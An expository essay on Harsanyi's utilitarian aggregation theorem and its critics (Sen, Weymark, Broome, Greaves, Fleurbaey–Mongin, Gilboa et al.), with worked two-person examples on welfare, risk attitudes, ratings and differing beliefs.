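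De Meyer and Mongin represent each option by a list of the users' utilities and the decision maker's own. They prove that if the set of these lists is convex, Pareto indifference holds exactly when the decision maker's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities plus a constant. The theorem does not involve probability. It works because, for any two options, convexity guarantees a third that is halfway between them for every user and for the decision maker. By Pareto indifference, every option with the same user utilities as this third option has the same value for the decision maker. The decision maker's value therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line between attainable combinations of user utilities, as a weighted sum does.

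Lotteries make the set of longer lists convex because everyone, including the decision maker, values an even chance of two outcomes at the average of their values. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, keep the convexity condition but drop continuity and completeness and allow infinitely many people. Pareto indifference still implies a linear relationship, which supports the view that convexity is the essential condition.

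### Using time, money or land instead of chance

Even when every outcome is certain, outcomes can sometimes be mixed by dividing time or resources between them instead of using a lottery. *Fair mixing* (2017) treats randomising between outcomes, giving each a share of the time and giving each a share of some resource as three ways to mix them. One of its examples is a public television station that divides its airtime between languages. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) likewise uses one mathematical framework for dividing money, dividing time and assigning probabilities.

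If Ada's and Ben's enjoyment is proportional to airtime, broadcasting in each language for half the year gives (5, 5) for certain. By outcome Pareto, this split is then better than the compromise, and no coin toss is needed.

Proportionality is a substantial assumption. *Fair mixing* assumes that a person's utility is the total share of the outcomes they like, and acknowledges that this is less natural for television because it rules out complementarities between outcomes. If half of a drama serial is worth little to anyone, splitting the year might give (2, 2), which would not beat the compromise. If the first few hours a week matter most, the split might give (7, 7), which is better for both people than the coin toss. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves a related result, that randomising improves on the best available trade-offs between performance and fairness only where their curve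 does not already bulge outward.

Taking turns has a further problem if people care more about the near future. Suppose each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If Ada and Ben alternate and Ada goes first, her periods carry about 52.6 per cent of the total weight, so she gets 5.26 and he gets 4.74 instead of 5 each. *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) describes a schedule that corrects this. In each period it selects the option whose accumulated weight is furthest below its target share. With m options and a discount factor above 1 − 1/m, a fixed schedule can exactly match any average that a lottery could produce.

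For two options, the discount factor must be above one half. If it were 0.4, the first period would carry 60 per cent of the weight, so no schedule could treat Ada and Ben equally. The result also assumes that everyone discounts the future at the same rate. When rates differ, the set of attainable averages can have gaps.

Even when dividing time works perfectly, it doesn't force the decision maker to add utilities. A decision maker who multiplies them scores the split year at 25, the compromise at 16 and a year in Ada's language alone at 0, and Outcome Pareto allows this ranking. To apply De Meyer and Mongin's theorem, we would have to assume that the decision maker, like the users, values the split year exactly halfway between a year in one language and a year in the other. Anyone who cares how evenly the year is divided will reject that assumption.

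The assumption is more natural in some cases. De Meyer and Mongin apply their theorem to people's probability judgements, using a result by the mathematician Lyapunov about quantities that add up over parts and are not concentrated at single points. The same mathematics applies to choosing which land to protect. If every user and the decision maker value a piece of land by adding up the values of its parts, and no single point has any value, the set of longer lists is convex. Pareto indifference then makes the decision maker's valuation a weighted sum of the users' valuations, without any lotteries. But we had to assume that the decision maker adds over pieces of land, much as Harsanyi assumed that the decision maker averages over chances.

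### When the numbers show only order

The geometry so far relies on distances between utility numbers. If the numbers are only ordinal, we can relabel Ada's 4 as 9 without changing her ranking. The three options become (10, 0), (0, 10) and (9, 4). The compromise now totals 13 and the others 10 each, so the plain sum selects the option that no weighted sum could select before.

Offering Ada a choice between the compromise and a fair coin toss between the two languages would distinguish the two labels. She prefers the coin toss if her vNM number for the compromise is 4, and the compromise if it is 9.

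Relabelling can make the sum rule select any outcome that outcome Pareto doesn't rule out. We can give every user a utility of 0 in the chosen outcome, utilities in a tiny range just above 0 for outcomes they like better, and utilities below −1 for outcomes they like less. Any other outcome that isn't exactly as good as the chosen one for every user must be worse for at least one of them, so its total is negative. Maximising the sum of ordinal utilities therefore excludes only outcomes that outcome Pareto already excludes.

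Some conditions on certain outcomes do lead to an additive rule, but they can still leave open which function of each utility is added. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, compares Harsanyi's theorem with a family of results in which the decision maker adds up m(uᵢ), where m is some increasing function. Pitis observes that m must be linear if the utilities of the users and the decision maker are all vNM utilities. Without gambles, m could also be a square root or a logarithm.

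## Are the utilities revealed by gambles the ones that should be added?

Harsanyi's theorem concerns vNM utilities, even when we use it to rank outcomes that are certain. Harsanyi presented it as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total welfare, where welfare means how well off people are. The economist Amartya Sen objected that vNM utilities need not measure welfare. The philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. Weymark later added that even the sum in Harsanyi's formula depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Mongin and Pivato treat the objection as technical, separate from the ethical objections to utilitarianism, so even a utilitarian can raise it.

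### Welfare and attitudes to risk

Sen accepted that the theorem is valid but questioned what its utilities measure. The vNM axioms yield a scale suited to choices under uncertainty, but we need not measure welfare on that scale. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote a 1986 passage in which Sen wrote that Harsanyi's approach has "no independent concept of individual utilities" and so establishes much less than the classical utilitarians claimed. The vNM scale and welfare are easy to confuse because both are called "utility". In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that using the word to mean how good things are for people has caused mistakes in economics since the mid-twentieth century.

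Suppose that we can measure Ada's and Ben's welfare on a shared scale without using gambles, and that each person's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare.

| Welfare (Ada, Ben) | Sum of welfare | vNM utilities (Ada, Ben) | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | **100** | (10, 0) | 10 |
| (36, 36) | 72 | (6, 6) | **12** |

Total welfare is higher in (100, 0), but the sum of vNM utilities is higher in (36, 36). Ada and Ben both prefer more welfare to less and satisfy all the vNM axioms, but they are cautious about risking welfare. A decision maker who satisfies Harsanyi's premises and weights the two people equally must therefore rank (36, 36) higher. A classical utilitarian would choose (100, 0).

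Unequal weights don't remove the conflict. If Ada's vNM utility gets more than 1.5 times the weight of Ben's, the weighted sum ranks (100, 0) above (36, 36). But the classical utilitarian also prefers (0, 100) to (36, 36), and matching that preference would require giving Ben's vNM utility more than 1.5 times the weight of Ada's.

This decision maker is a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a general analysis. Dietrich argues that vNM utility mixes a person's welfare with their attitude to risks in welfare, and proposes a different welfare measure that still relies only on ordinal evidence, such as choices or people's own comparisons of how well off they are. On that measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. Dietrich also objects that Harsanyi implicitly makes society neutral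 towards risks in welfare even if its members aren't, and suggests that society adopt their average attitude instead.

The prioritarian result depends on people being cautious. If Ada and Ben liked risk, and their vNM utilities were the squares of their welfare, the equally weighted sum would rank (100, 0) above (60, 60), by 10,000 to 7,200. But (60, 60) has more total welfare and divides it equally, so both a utilitarian and a prioritarian about welfare would rank it higher.

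A further problem arises when people differ in how cautious they are about gambles. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100, and Ada's vNM utility is ten times the square root of her welfare while Ben's equals his welfare, so both utilities also run from 0 to 100. If Ada gets 36 units of welfare and Ben gets none, their utilities add up to 60. If Ben gets the 36 units and Ada gets none, they add up to only 36. The sum is higher when Ada gets the welfare because she is more cautious about gambles, even though neither outcome involves a gamble. Weighting the two utilities differently could make the outcomes tie at 36 units, but no weights would make them tie at every level of welfare.

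Many people would want to keep risk attitudes out of a choice that involves no risk. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) proves that no way of evaluating options can do this while also meeting even quite weak requirements of rationality under risk and respect for individual preferences. Harsanyi's premises require both, and so allow risk attitudes to affect the ranking of outcomes that are certain.

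How far vNM utility departs from welfare depends on why people are cautious. Economists often explain caution about money by saying that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If that were the only reason, vNM utilities would measure how much each dollar matters. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that people also have an attitude to "pure risk" that is independent of how much they value money. If so, two people could value every extra dollar alike and still have different vNM utilities. This supports Sen's doubt, though it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

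Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose policies by adding vNM utilities while refusing to call them measures of welfare, a "cumbersome camouflage operation" (quoted in Greaves (2017), *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). Sen had already written an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they don't come from gambles. The other answers, "They reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps". Harsanyi's reply succeeds against someone who already chooses policies by adding vNM utilities and objects only to calling them measures of welfare, but it gives no reason to add the numbers that Sen's second speaker has in mind.

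### A sum or only an additive formula

Weymark's part of the objection doesn't require a separate measure of welfare. It relies only on the fact that many sets of numbers represent the same ranking of lotteries. Suppose Harsanyi's theorem gives u = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where we have chosen units that make every weight 1. We can replace each user's numbers by vᵢ = φᵢ(uᵢ) and the decision maker's by v = φ(u), where all these functions are increasing. If φᵢ⁻¹ is the function that undoes φᵢ, the same theorem now reads

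v = φ(φ₁⁻¹(v₁) + φ₂⁻¹(v₂) + … + φₙ⁻¹(vₙ)).

For example, if no utility is negative, we can square every utility, including the decision maker's. For two users the formula becomes v = (√v₁ + √v₂)². An outcome with vNM utilities of 10 and 0 now gives the users 100 and 0, and the decision maker values it at 100. An outcome with vNM utilities of 6 and 6 gives them 36 and 36, and the decision maker values it at 144. The decision maker still prefers the second outcome, but the formula is now merely additive, because we have to take the square root of each user's number before adding.

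The numbers are the same as in the table of welfare, but here 100 and 36 need not measure anything beyond order. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 1991) concludes that whether the formula is linear has no significance, because we don't have to use vNM representations.

The choice of representation doesn't affect the decision. Harsanyi's premises determine the ranking of outcomes once we know the weights, so every version of the formula ranks them the same way. If Weymark is right, we can't conclude that the decision maker is a utilitarian just because the formula is a sum. We could equally well describe the same decision maker as a prioritarian by assigning the users different numbers.

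### Mixing lotteries

Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse replied, drawing on the theory of measurement, that the vNM theory contains more than a ranking. If we only know which of two rods is longer, any numbers in the right order can represent their lengths. But we can also lay rods end to end. If we require the combined rod's number to be the sum of the other two, only the unit of length remains arbitrary.

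We can mix any two lotteries by tossing a coin, fair or biased, to decide which one to play. Broome argued that a full description of preferences in the vNM theory has to include this mixing as well as the ranking. If the utility of a mixture must be the average of the two lotteries' utilities, weighted by their chances, we can no longer square the utilities. For example, an even mixture of lotteries worth 6 and 10 is worth 8. Squaring turns these values into 36, 100 and 64, but the average of 36 and 100 is 68.

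In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had ignored this feature of the theory, but denies that it gives a compelling ethical reason to treat utility as cardinal. He extends the original objection to the fuller description, which includes mixing. This is possible because the squared scale also has an exact rule for even mixtures, which is to take the square roots, average them and square the result. For 36 and 100, this gives 64, the correct value. Similarly, we could represent length on an exponential scale, on which laying rods end to end corresponds to multiplying their numbers. Addition and averaging are more convenient, but convenience is a poor reason for giving one person's interests priority over another's.

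Even if Broome and Risse were right about measurement, they would have answered only Weymark's part of the objection. Mixing is an operation on chances, and a scale that represents it by averaging has a good claim to be the natural scale for gambles. Sen never denied that. To answer Sen, we would need a reason to think that a lottery halfway between two others on this scale is also halfway between them in welfare. Another of Broome's proposals bears on this, but Weymark shows that it adds comparisons of preference strength to the expected utility axioms, so it goes beyond the theory Harsanyi used.

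### Whether "well-being" already had a scale

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by suggesting that the early utilitarians' use of words such as "well-being" and "happiness" may have settled which lives are better for a person without settling how much better they are. Greaves compares this to calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another, which could mean twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume. On all three meanings, the same package is bigger. But a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide only on the first meaning, so the question of whether it needs one has no answer until someone chooses a meaning.

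On this view, the dispute over whether vNM utility is really well-being is about words, and Greaves calls it "a semantic storm in a teacup". "Well-being" had never picked out a definite quantity distinct from vNM utility, so Harsanyi didn't confuse the two. He gave the word a precise meaning that was compatible with how people already used it, much as one might define "size" as volume. He then showed that, given his premises, overall good is a weighted sum of well-being in that sense.

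This defence would fail if the older usage had already picked out some other scale, so Greaves looks for one that doesn't depend on gambles. If well-being is just happiness, we might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, as long as there are finitely many. We might instead find that happiness depends on something measurable in the brain, such as how fast certain neurons fire. We could also divide a life into components such as health, education and food, and look for a scale on which their contributions add up. That works only if the value of each component doesn't depend on the others, which Greaves finds implausible in this example.

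She argues that the vNM scale fits ordinary talk about well-being better than the two physical scales do. Counting levels of happiness might put far more steps between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even if most people would judge the two improvements equally large. The vNM scale comes from judgements about which gambles are better for someone, so it has some connection with how much a change matters. She tentatively concludes that either "well-being" always meant something with the same spacing as vNM utility, or its meaning was open between that and other scales.

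Greaves takes each person's ranking of lotteries to show which are better for that person, not necessarily the ones they prefer. So a traveller's nerves affect Bangkok's vNM number only if they affect how good the gambles are for the traveller. This removes some of the cases in which vNM utility and welfare seem to diverge. But it means that we can't get the numbers from people's choices alone, because somebody has to judge how good each gamble is for each person.

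This is plausible as an account of what the classical utilitarians meant, but it is less useful to someone who already has numbers from another source. Greaves accepts that there is a real question whether a count of happiness levels would match the vNM scale, and the same question arises for a user's ratings out of ten. Calling the traveller's vNM number for Bangkok "well-being" gives us no reason to add the traveller's ratings.

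A definition also doesn't settle whether to choose (100, 0) or (36, 36), because these are different outcomes for two people whatever we call the scale. Harsanyi's premises can settle that choice, but the new terminology doesn't help a decision maker who doubts them. If the meaning of "well-being" was open, Dietrich is as free as Harsanyi to fix it, and may describe the same ranking as prioritarian.

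### A utilitarian who satisfies Harsanyi's premises

One way to answer Sen's complaint is to define the utilitarian's welfare numbers independently and then see whether Harsanyi's theorem leads back to them. Mongin (1994) took a step towards this by restating the theorem for many possible sets of individual utilities at once. He argued that this answered at least one of Sen's main objections, though he still took the utilities to be vNM utilities. Another approach adds an axiom that directly links people's gambles to the strength of their preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin reject this because the axiom comes too close to assuming the conclusion.

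Their own theorem starts from a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by u₁* + u₂* + … + uₙ*, where uᵢ* is user i's welfare. It makes the following assumptions:

- Outcomes are ways of allocating goods, and we can get from any allocation to any other by continuous changes.
- Each user ranks lotteries according to the vNM axioms, with continuous vNM utilities uᵢ.
- Each uᵢ* is continuous and ranks outcomes in the same order as user i does, but its spacing can differ from that of uᵢ.
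- The possible combinations of welfare levels fill a connected region, so that (apart from points on its edge) we can change one user's welfare slightly while leaving everyone else's the same.
- The utilitarian's ranking of outcomes can be extended to a ranking of lotteries that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin call this Assumption H.

Each uᵢ* is therefore a vNM utility function for user i. The proof compares two ways of writing the utilitarian's values.

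1. By Assumption H, Harsanyi's theorem applies to the extended ranking. The utilitarian therefore has a vNM function u equal to b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₙuₙ. (We can choose zero points so that there is no constant.)

2. On certain outcomes, u must also agree with the ranking by total welfare. So u = f(u₁* + u₂* + … + uₙ*) for some increasing function f.

3. Since uᵢ and uᵢ* rank outcomes in the same order, bᵢuᵢ is some function gᵢ of uᵢ*. If we write zᵢ for user i's welfare, the two expressions for u give

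   f(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + … + gₙ(zₙ).

4. Now raise the first user's welfare by some amount d. The right-hand side rises by g₁(z₁ + d) − g₁(z₁), which doesn't depend on anyone else's welfare. But if the second user had been better off, the total on the left would have started higher. So f must rise by the same amount when we add d to different totals. A continuous function with this property is a straight line, and each gᵢ must then be a straight line with the same slope. (Fleurbaey and Mongin rely on a theorem by Rado and Baker for the general case, in which not every combination of welfare levels is possible.)

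5. Therefore bᵢuᵢ = a·uᵢ* + cᵢ, with the same positive a for everyone. Welfare and vNM utility differ only in zero point and unit.

Square-root utilities can't satisfy these conditions. The outcomes (100, 0), (36, 64) and (0, 100) have the same total welfare, so the utilitarian is indifferent between them. Their weighted sums of vNM utilities are 10b₁, 6b₁ + 8b₂ and 10b₂. The first and last sums are equal only if b₁ = b₂, which makes the middle sum 14b₁ rather than 10b₁. All three are therefore equal only if both weights are zero, but then the decision maker would be indifferent between all outcomes.

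Harsanyi's theorem now implies that any other decision maker who satisfies his premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the uᵢ*, the same welfare numbers that the classical utilitarian adds. This also deals with Weymark's part of the objection, because the functions that could have made the formula nonlinear have turned out to be straight lines. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so such a decision maker might count Ada's welfare three times as much as Ben's. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that this result falls short of classical utilitarianism.

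The assumption about welfare levels is essential. Suppose only one of Ada and Ben can ever have more than zero welfare. A decision maker who adds up the square roots of their welfare then ranks all certain outcomes exactly as the classical utilitarian does, since a number and its square root rise together. That decision maker can satisfy Assumption H by ranking lotteries by the expected sum of square roots, but the vNM utilities still don't match welfare.

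Private goods usually provide enough variety. If Ada is the only one who cares about her food, throwing some of it away changes only her welfare. With public goods, such as parks, the users must differ enough in what they want. Fleurbaey and Mongin also prove a version for any kind of outcome, including a short list of options. In that version, the utilitarian starts by adding up welfare numbers for lotteries as well as for outcomes that are certain, and the lotteries provide the variety that a short list lacks.

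How much this answers Sen depends on whether a utilitarian should accept Assumption H. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi could hardly reject it, because he imposed the same conditions on every decision maker. They also point out that no single assumption of theirs implies that vNM utilities measure welfare. But anyone who thinks that Ada and Ben are cautious about risking welfare can instead conclude that a utilitarian must reject Assumption H. Such a utilitarian could rank lotteries by expected total welfare, which satisfies the vNM axioms but sometimes violates Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin mention doubts about applying both the vNM axioms and the Pareto principle to social choices under risk, and they describe their theorem as an answer to Sen, not a proof of utilitarianism.

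Assumption H also requires the utilitarian to accept conditions on gambles that may never be available, even though the argument began with outcomes that are certain and a sum that doesn't involve chance. Without those conditions, vNM utility could be related to welfare by any continuous, increasing function, including the square root.

Greaves objects that the theorem treats uᵢ* as an independent measure of well-being. She argues that if well-being has no definite scale apart from gambles, adding a symbol for one doesn't create it. But the theorem applies to any numbers a decision maker proposes to add, whatever they measure, provided they are continuous, rank outcomes as the users do and vary enough. If a decision maker adds ratings out of ten, for instance, we can test the ratings by asking the users about gambles. The traveller's ratings fail because they put Bangkok much closer to Amsterdam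 than the vNM scale does. A decision maker who adds such ratings over a wide enough range of outcomes can't also satisfy Harsanyi's premises about lotteries.

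## Does the theorem apply again once the decision maker faces uncertainty?

Real decisions nearly always involve chance. A hospital doesn't know how well a treatment will work, and a television station doesn't know who will watch. But this uncertainty doesn't by itself allow a decision maker who has only ratings to cite Harsanyi's theorem for maximising their expected sum. The theorem concerns vNM utilities, and averaging a user's ratings over the possible results of a gamble assumes that the ratings are utilities of that kind.

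### Expected ratings

When the numbers measure well-being, Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis. Under it, one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. A moderate level of well-being for sure would then be exactly as good as an even chance of doubling it or losing it all. Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality between people, the same attitude to risk in well-being must be correct for everyone, and risk neutrality seems the natural candidate because it favours neither caution nor boldness. But this defence assumes Harsanyi's premises, so it can't be used to show whether they hold for a set of ratings.

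Suppose Ada and Ben rate outcomes from 0 to 100, and each ranks gambles by the expected square root of the rating. The decision maker can either choose (36, 36) for certain or toss a fair coin that gives them (100, 100) or (0, 0).

| Option | Expected sum of ratings | Expected square root, for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | **100** | 5 |
| (36, 36) for certain | 72 | **6** |

A decision maker who maximises the expected sum of ratings tosses the coin, although both users would rather have the certain outcome. Each user finds the toss as good as a sure rating of 25, because the square root of 25 is 5, but the decision maker values it at 50 for each. The same conflict arises for any certain outcome that gives both users the same rating between 25 and 50. Ada and Ben want the same thing, and every result treats them equally, so they disagree with the decision maker only about risk.

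This decision maker satisfies the vNM axioms and never violates outcome Pareto. What fails is lottery Pareto, and without it Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply.

The decision maker can fix this by adding the square roots instead. The coin toss is then worth 10 and the certain outcome 12, so the decision maker agrees with both users. But the sum of the square roots is also higher for (36, 36) than for (100, 0), while the plain total is higher for (100, 0). A decision maker who adopts the square roots to handle gambles must therefore also reverse a choice that involves no gamble.

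We could try to keep the ratings for certain outcomes and use the square roots only for gambles. For each user, the decision maker finds the sure rating that the user considers just as good as the gamble, then adds these ratings. The original coin toss now scores 25 + 25 = 50, which is below 72, as both users want. Certain outcomes still rank by their total ratings, and lottery Pareto holds.

This method runs into difficulty when the coin decides between (100, 0) and (0, 100). Each user again finds the toss as good as a sure 25, so the toss scores 50, and the decision maker prefers a certain (30, 30), which scores 60. But both possible results of the toss total 100, so the decision maker turns it down knowing that either result would rank above (30, 30). This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its result is better in every possible case. Mongin and Pivato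 report that decision theorists find this principle compelling, and many alternatives to expected utility keep it.

A cleverer method wouldn't help. Ada and Ben both prefer (30, 30) to the coin toss, since the square root of 30 is about 5.5, so lottery Pareto requires the decision maker to prefer it too. Dominance requires the opposite of anyone who ranks outcomes by total ratings. With users like these, no way of ranking gambles can satisfy both principles and also agree with the sum of ratings when outcomes are certain. (The Fleurbaey–Mongin theorem reaches a more general version of this conclusion from stronger premises.)

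A defender of the ratings can give up lottery Pareto. Greaves lists several authors who reject it, including Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who wrote "Decide as You Would with Full Information!" That advice supports the second coin toss, because a decision maker who knew how the coin would land would choose its result over (30, 30) either way. But it doesn't support the first, because a decision maker who knew that the coin would give (0, 0) would choose (36, 36). To defend the first toss, the decision maker has to claim that expected ratings measure how good a gamble is for Ada and Ben, and that both of them are wrong about a risk that affects nobody else.

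*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) also treats lottery Pareto as the weak point in Harsanyi's argument. In a simple society where people care only about their own money, lottery Pareto requires society to have the same attitude to risk as its members. Harsanyi had argued that people who act for society should follow higher standards of rationality than they do in private. The paper objects that lottery Pareto stops society from being more cautious than its members, which looks like the opposite of a higher standard. This objection supports letting society be more cautious, but a decision maker who adds Ada's and Ben's ratings takes risks that neither of them wants.

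The choice of scale matters less when the possible results are close together. If a coin toss gives Ada a rating of 60 or 68, its expected rating is 64, and she finds it as good as a certain rating of 63.94. Expected ratings may therefore be a good guide to small risks for one person, but they don't settle even small trade-offs between people. If Ada's rating is 81 and Ben's is 4, one extra point raises the square root of Ben's rating by more than four times as much as it raises the square root of Ada's.

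### When users disagree about the chances

So far Ada and Ben have agreed that the coin is fair. Harsanyi's theorem assumes such agreement, because each lottery comes with its probabilities. Economists call this "risk" and use "uncertainty" for cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, as when people bet on a horse race. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences among uncertain options satisfy a set of axioms, we can use those preferences to derive both a utility function and the person's own probabilities. Two reasonable people may then have different probabilities as well as different utilities.

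Suppose Ada thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent and Ben thinks it is 40 per cent. A decision maker who adds their expected utilities gives Ada's utility in the rain a weight of 0.6 and Ben's a weight of 0.4. In dry weather the weights are reversed. If the choice is between 10 units of utility for Ada and 10 for Ben, the decision maker prefers to give them to Ada if it rains and to Ben if it doesn't. No single utility function over outcomes can represent this, because the trade-off between Ada's interests and Ben's depends on the weather.

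Multiplying Ada's utility by a fixed weight doesn't help, since it changes her share in both kinds of weather by the same factor. Mongin proved in 1995 that this problem is general. If two users and the decision maker all satisfy Savage's axioms, the decision maker satisfies the Pareto principle for uncertain options, and the users agree about at least one pair of options, then users with different utility functions must have identical probabilities. According to Mongin and Pivato, the impossibility remains if we replace Savage's main axiom with statewise dominance, which is much weaker. (The AI researcher Andrew Critch has a related result about machines that serve people with different beliefs.)

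We can escape the impossibility by restricting the Pareto principle, and there is a good reason to do so. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing (fatally) at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight, and the Pareto principle therefore ranks the duel higher. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a decision maker who adds the two utilities would rather they didn't fight, however likely the decision maker thinks each man is to win.

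Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it. Their reason is that the men want opposite results and have contradictory beliefs about which result is likely, and these two disagreements cancel out. Mongin (2015) calls this "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. He argues that a shared preference binds a decision maker only if people also share their reasons for it, including their probabilities and utilities. He thinks that spurious unanimity can occur even when outcomes are certain, so his argument also threatens outcome Pareto, though less severely than it threatens the version for uncertain options.

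Gilboa and colleagues apply Pareto indifference only to options for which all users agree on the probability of every result. These are lotteries in Harsanyi's sense, so by his theorem the decision maker's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of the users' utilities. The restricted condition also determines how to combine beliefs. If every user gives an event an even chance, each is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it for the same prizes. The decision maker must then be indifferent too, and so must also give the event an even chance. Building on this, Gilboa and colleagues prove that the decision maker's probability for any event is a weighted average of the users' probabilities. As in Harsanyi's theorem, excluding negative weights requires stronger conditions. In the duel, weighting the two men's probabilities equally gives each man an even chance of winning, which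 makes the duel worth −2 to each.

Averaging beliefs can go wrong when people know different things. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, Ada and Ben initially give three possible states of the world probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. Ada then learns that the third state is false, and Ben learns that the first is false. Each now gives the middle state about 4 per cent and the other remaining state about 96 per cent. An average of their beliefs still gives the middle state only about 4 per cent, even though together they have enough information to prove that it is the true one.

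Now suppose that one option is worth 100 to both of them in the first and third states and nothing in the middle state, while another is worth 100 only in the middle state. Ada and Ben each think that the first option has a 96 per cent chance of success. They agree on the probability of every result, so even the restricted Pareto principle (in its strict form) requires the decision maker to choose the first option, which is certain to fail. Ada and Ben arrive at the same 96 per cent only because Ada is counting on one state and Ben on another.

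Later work treats what to believe and whose interests count as separate questions. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) uses events about which people almost agree, however much their forecasts differ. For example, people who expect very different temperatures tomorrow might all think the tenth decimal place is almost as likely to be odd as even. A Pareto condition restricted to ever finer events of this kind is enough to make the decision maker's utility for outcomes a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and it leaves the decision maker's beliefs unconstrained. The result allows for users who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities.

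This is probably the best available way to extend Harsanyi's conclusion to users who disagree about the facts. It keeps the sum and drops the part of the earlier solution that failed in the three-state example. But the utilities in the sum still come from how the users rank uncertain options, so the result gives no more support to adding ratings than the original theorem did.

Letting people leave some options unranked doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) combines the usual Pareto principle with a condition that society may rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one person does. Society can then respect people's preferences only if everyone shares a single set of probabilities.

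A decision maker could instead apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes, and use their own probabilities for everything else. Mongin and Pivato discuss an objection by the philosophers Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, who point out that what counts as an outcome in one description is uncertain in a more detailed one. For example, the outcome "Ada gets the job" leaves open whether she will enjoy the work. Hild and colleagues construct a case in which a decision maker who keeps refining the description keeps switching between two options. If outcomes are fully specified, there is nothing left to refine. But in practice, a user who rates "Ada gets the job" has already made some judgement about chances, and the rating may include it.

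### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other main argument uses lotteries even when nobody is uncertain about the world. He asks what an impartial observer would choose if they had an equal chance of being each person affected. For this observer, an outcome that is certain for n people becomes a lottery with n equally likely results, one for each person the observer could be. The argument has four steps.

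1. The observer ranks pairs, each consisting of an outcome and a person. For instance, the observer may compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry. Taking someone's place includes taking on their tastes.
2. The observer also ranks lotteries over these pairs and satisfies the vNM axioms. There is therefore a function v that gives each pair a utility.
3. If the observer is sure to be a particular person, they rank options as that person does. Harsanyi calls this the principle of acceptance.
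4. One outcome is better than another overall exactly when the observer prefers it while having an equal chance of being each person.

Together, these steps imply that the decision maker should rank outcomes by

W(O) = [v(O, 1) + v(O, 2) + … + v(O, n)] / n.

With a fixed number of people, ranking by this average is the same as ranking by the sum.

If the principle of acceptance covers each person's ranking of lotteries, v must agree with that person's vNM utility except for the zero point and unit. In the earlier fruit example, Ann's utilities were 0 for a coconut, 0.75 for an apple and 1 for a banana, while Bob's utility for a strawberry was 0.5. Suppose the observer values being Ann at 0.2 with a coconut and 1 with a banana, and being Bob at 0 with a coconut and 0.9 with a banana. Being Ann with an apple is then worth 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8, and being Bob with a strawberry is worth 0.5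 × 0.9 = 0.45. An equal chance of each is worth 0.625.

We can't get the values 0.2, 1, 0 and 0.9 from Ann's and Bob's own preferences, which only tell us where each fruit lies on that person's scale. The observer has to compare Ann's life with Bob's. A different observer who thought that a banana did Bob only half as much good would give him half the weight and could rank some allocations differently. Harsanyi accepted that his axioms don't make all observers agree, but thought that observers would agree if they knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture. Mongin and Pivato doubt that empathy can go that far. Alice may imagine some of what mattered to Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of it. Later proofs need fewer comparisons from the observer. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) describes a version by Edi Karni and John Weymark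 that still yields a sum, although the observer always has an equal chance of being each person and follows a person's preference whenever two options differ only in the lottery that this person faces.

If we only want to rank outcomes that are certain, the users don't need to have vNM utilities. As Mongin and Pivato note, the formula for W still follows even if only the observer satisfies the vNM axioms. This seems to suit a decision maker with ratings, except that the function v then takes its spacing from the observer's attitude to gambles over who to be. Acceptance requires only that v rank outcomes as each user does. An observer who is neutral about risks in ratings values (100, 0) at 50 and (36, 36) at 36. One who averages the square roots of the ratings values them at 5 and 6. Both observers are impartial and accept Ada's and Ben's rankings of outcomes, but they disagree because one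 is more willing to risk being the person who gets nothing.

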